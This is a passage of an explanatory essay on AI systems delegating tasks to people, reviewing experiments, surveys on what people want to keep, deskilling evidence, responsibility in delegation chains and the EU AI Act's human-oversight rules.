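The AI alone classified 75.8% of all the test pictures correctly, but only 60% of those it passed on. Together, the AI and the people in the first group reached 80.0%, more than either alone.

The 17-point difference in the first row doesn't mean that people became better at the task, because the AI had picked pictures that people tend to get right. Hemmer and colleagues agree that the changed mix of pictures explains the results. They also argue that people did better because they felt more capable. But the researchers measured confidence after the 20 pictures, so people may have felt capable because they had just recognized most of them. The same applies to satisfaction, since one of its three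 questions was about how satisfied people were with their performance.

Knowing that an AI had chosen their tasks made no detectable difference to people's accuracy, satisfaction or confidence. This is some evidence that people don't resent an AI assigning their work, although the work took ten minutes and the stakes were low. The experiment had no group in which people decided what to delegate, so it can't show whether delegation works better when people or the AI decide.

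### Whether people are left with the hard cases

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to take over routine work and leave people with complex cases and system failures. Whether this happens depends on the rule the AI follows:

| Study | What the AI passed to people | People's accuracy on all items | People's accuracy on the items passed on |
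|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne photographs | Items it was unsure about | 72% | about 59% |
| GPT-5-mini's questions | Items it was least sure about | 44% | 28% |
| Hemmer and colleagues | Items it thought people were more likely to get right | 67% | 84% |

The studies used different items, so the rule may not explain all of the difference between their results. Because the same items are often hard for both people and AI, a rule based only on the AI's confidence leaves people with a harder mix than they had before. A rule that also takes into account how likely people are to succeed can give them items that suit them.

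That prediction needs data about people. Hemmer and colleagues trained their AI on several hundred pictures, each with a human answer. A hospital with years of recorded diagnoses has similar data, but someone who has just started using a chatbot does not.

People in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied when they got more cases right, so workers who are given mostly hard cases might become less satisfied.

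### Mistakes that the AI doesn't notice

An AI that is confidently wrong about a case won't pass it to a person. The accuracies Hemmer and colleagues report imply that their AI passed about 17% of the pictures to a person and was right on only 79% of those it kept. Out of 100 pictures, it would have got 24 wrong alone, and it kept about 17 of those. So a person and an AI can do better together than either would alone, even when no person sees most of the AI's mistakes. The Cologne network, by contrast, kept only one of its 23 mistakes.

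People make confident mistakes too, as they did in Cologne. The objection therefore applies to whichever of the two, the person or the AI, keeps more of the cases it gets wrong, and this will differ from one system to another.

An organization can estimate how often the AI is wrong on the items it keeps by also sending people a random sample of them. In a sample of 50, the Cologne network would have made fewer than one mistake on average, and Hemmer and colleagues' AI about ten. Someone has to establish the right answers for the sample, and the participants in these experiments were wrong too often to do that alone.

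### Losing practice

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who step in only when something goes wrong will lack the practice to handle it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in the 1980s and now known as the "paradox of automation". They are especially concerned about junior staff, who often learn through the simple, repetitive tasks that organizations are likely to automate first. They suggest giving people some work that the AI would otherwise do, and giving juniors tasks slightly beyond their skills while the AI gradually withdraws its help. Having people do the random sample of the AI's items would also give them practice.

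The paper offers no data on this. The closest evidence comes from doctors who used AI as an assistant. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had begun using AI for some examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

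The delegation experiments were too short to show any loss of skill. In principle, people lose practice whether they delegate to the AI or the AI delegates to them. People who hand over what they find difficult stop practising difficult items, while an AI that passes on only the items it is uncertain about leaves people without practice on the easy ones. It isn't obvious which loss matters more.

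### Control over one's work

An experiment in *The New Social Image* (2026) suggests that people mind an AI taking the initiative more than they mind it being good at the job. Participants rated a worker's autonomy when the AI was more or less competent and more or less proactive. The ratings averaged 2.4 when the AI was both highly competent and highly proactive, and about 3.7 in the other three combinations, including when it was highly competent but waited for instructions.

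Tomašev and colleagues cite studies linking software that assigns work in ride-hailing and logistics to stress, health risks and worse jobs. Those two industries are the largest real cases of software assigning work to people. But the software also sets performance targets and enforces rules, so the harm may not come from how tasks are assigned.

Whoever divides the work also decides how much workers' enjoyment of it counts. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to act as managers and assign projects to a person or an AI. For each project, the managers read how accurate the person and the AI were likely to be and how much the person would enjoy the work, on a scale that went up to 100, with negative values for dislike. On average, they treated 3.5 points of enjoyment as worth one percentage point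 of accuracy. In a second experiment, the figure was 3.0 points for low-stakes projects and 6.1 for high-stakes ones.

These managers in effect followed a modified version of the delegation rule. With accuracy in percentage points, *e* for enjoyment and *k* for the number of points that offset one point of accuracy, they roughly gave the project to the person when

*h* − *a* + *e*/*k* > 0.

Suppose the person is 80% accurate, the AI is 90% accurate and the person's enjoyment is 40. At low stakes, *e*/*k* is about 13, so the person gets the project. At high stakes, *e*/*k* is about 6.5, so the AI gets the project.

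Collins and colleagues also gave these choices to 21 language models. All of them put more weight on accuracy as the stakes rose, and 20 changed more than people did. Compared with people, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight for low-stakes projects, and 19 gave it less for high-stakes ones. Five never let enjoyment outweigh accuracy when the stakes were high. An organization that lets a language model assign work would also adopt that model's trade-off between enjoyment and accuracy, which varied widely across models. Nobody in the study did the projects, so it shows how people decide for others, not what workers would accept.

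### Who answers for a mistake

Tomašev and colleagues treat delegating a task as passing on authority and responsibility as well as the work. When one AI agent passes part of a task to another, which passes part of that to a third, the person who started the chain can't reasonably check every step. The researchers worry that organizations will put people into such chains mainly to take the blame. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A doctor who signs off a list of scans that software has cleared, with no time to look at any, would be in that position.

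One paper proposes that at set points in a chain of delegation, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. The paper does not test this proposal.

Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, apply principal-agent theory, which deals with conflicts that arise when one party acts on behalf of another. From a literature review and interviews, they conclude that delegation from AI to people creates new tensions that the theory's classical solutions don't fully cover. Neither paper measures how often responsibility becomes unclear in practice, so the objection rests on argument and interviews.

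### The same question in control rooms

Researchers who study how people operate aircraft and industrial plants faced this question long before language models existed. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) traces the field to Paul Fitts's 1951 work on which jobs suit people and which suit machines. Designers later turned to systems in which the division of jobs could change during the work, which raised the question of who should change it.

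Adaptive automation switches itself on, for instance when it detects that a pilot is overloaded, while the operator has to switch on adaptable automation. Supporters of adaptive automation point out that an overloaded operator can't handle another decision. Supporters of adaptable automation reply that operators lose track of a system that changes on its own.

Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012), in *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress*, trained 36 people on a simulated industrial process and then had them run it for four hours, partly in loud noise. For some, the automation changed in response to events or to their own performance, while others controlled it themselves. Neither arrangement clearly led to better performance, though with only about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.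 Those in control managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

The result is consistent with the one from Cologne. The Cologne network did better because it could predict which images it would get right, whereas these operators were choosing how much help to have with one continuous job. On this evidence, letting people decide benefits them even when it doesn't improve the outcome.

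### Sharing the decision

Baird and Maruping (2021), in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, argued that information systems research had treated software as a passive tool. In their framework, a person and a system can each delegate to the other, and researchers should look at what each party brings to the work, its preferences and its role. Uuras (2023), in *Delegating tasks to ChatGPT*, a master's thesis, summarizes the central idea as people delegating tasks to these systems instead of simply using them. The framework gives researchers terms for describing how people and systems divide work but doesn't predict which division will work best.

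In the screening programmes, people set the cut-off and the AI sorted the scans, which suits the abilities of each. People weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm, and the software rates how suspicious each scan looks. But a software update can make the cut-off outdated, so someone has to keep checking the scans that the AI handles alone.

Alternatively, either side could hand items to the other, as *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes. How much this helps depends on how well the AI chooses which items to keep. The Cologne network was hardly ever wrong on the images it kept, so people who took some of them back would nearly always have done no better, and often worse. Hemmer and colleagues' AI was wrong on a fifth of the pictures it kept, so people would have more mistakes to correct, if they could tell which pictures it got wrong.

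The AI could also propose what to do and wait for a person's approval. But approving each item separately uses up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. Tomašev and colleagues expect people who get too many requests to start approving them out of habit. They suggest letting the AI proceed with minor or clear-cut tasks and making people justify their approval when it is more uncertain.

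Uncertainty is a poor trigger for requesting approval if the AI doesn't recognize its own mistakes, because it would then ask about the wrong items. Some of the other task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list don't have this problem. People can decide beforehand that an agent may draft an email but not send it, or propose a financial trade but not carry it out, because they know which actions are hard to undo. An AI that is confidently wrong would still have to ask before taking those actions.

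### What people say they want

Lubars and Tan surveyed people on Mechanical Turk about 100 tasks, collecting five answers per task in each of two versions of the survey. People could choose to have no AI, to lead with the AI assisting, to have the AI lead and ask them when appropriate, or to leave everything to the AI. The third option is close to AI-to-human delegation. People most often chose to lead with the AI assisting, and no task had an average preference for full automation.

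That last result is weaker than it sounds. People who rated the same task for themselves hardly agreed with each other, and averaging scattered answers gives a figure near the middle. Cleaning one's house and breaking up with a partner were among the tasks they disagreed about most.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine tasks from a set of 45 and said how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. For emotional support and mental health, 32% wanted no AI at all, compared with 10% for travel. For personal finance, 17% wanted the AI to do everything and 19% wanted it to do nothing.

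The wording differs too much from the 2019 survey to show a trend. When Wheeler and colleagues asked how far the AI should lead in a joint team, the average was 2.65 out of 5, so people were more willing to give an AI work than to give it the lead. People also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. They wanted it to assist in 66% of answers and to carry out the task itself in 48%, and some answers included both. The researchers report that participants often wanted to keep oversight or the final decision, but only 9% of the answers said so explicitly, though others may have taken it for granted.

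Wheeler and colleagues also describe a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 work tasks. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. The experts were judging what AI could do, and workers may have had other reasons for wanting control. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, for example, people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation.

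Trust in the AI correlated with people's wishes more strongly than anything else the survey measured, and it was also the strongest factor in 2019. But trust can be misplaced. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who had felt more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in what they produced with it (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. The study's statistics imply only about 20 participants. Surveys like these are good evidence of which tasks people want to keep for themselves, but weak evidence of whether people or AI would do them better.

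### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output in any particular situation, and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context.

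The article doesn't require a person to look at every result. Its only specific rule of that kind requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Software that sorts items could therefore comply in principle. But overseers can't override a result they never see, and the article doesn't specify how they would override results for scans that software clears alone.

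The experiments suggest that people will find the first requirement, understanding the system's limits, the hardest to meet. Even the people who saw Spitzer and colleagues' charts of the AI's accuracy didn't outperform the AI.

The Act may also apply to software that assigns work, because Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits. An AI that passes items to people only because it is unsure of the answers would probably not count. One that learned each worker's strengths probably would, although that design is more likely to give people items they can do. Hemmer and colleagues' AI falls somewhere in between, because it learned from the combined answers of many people.

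None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for Annex III uses, which include employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.
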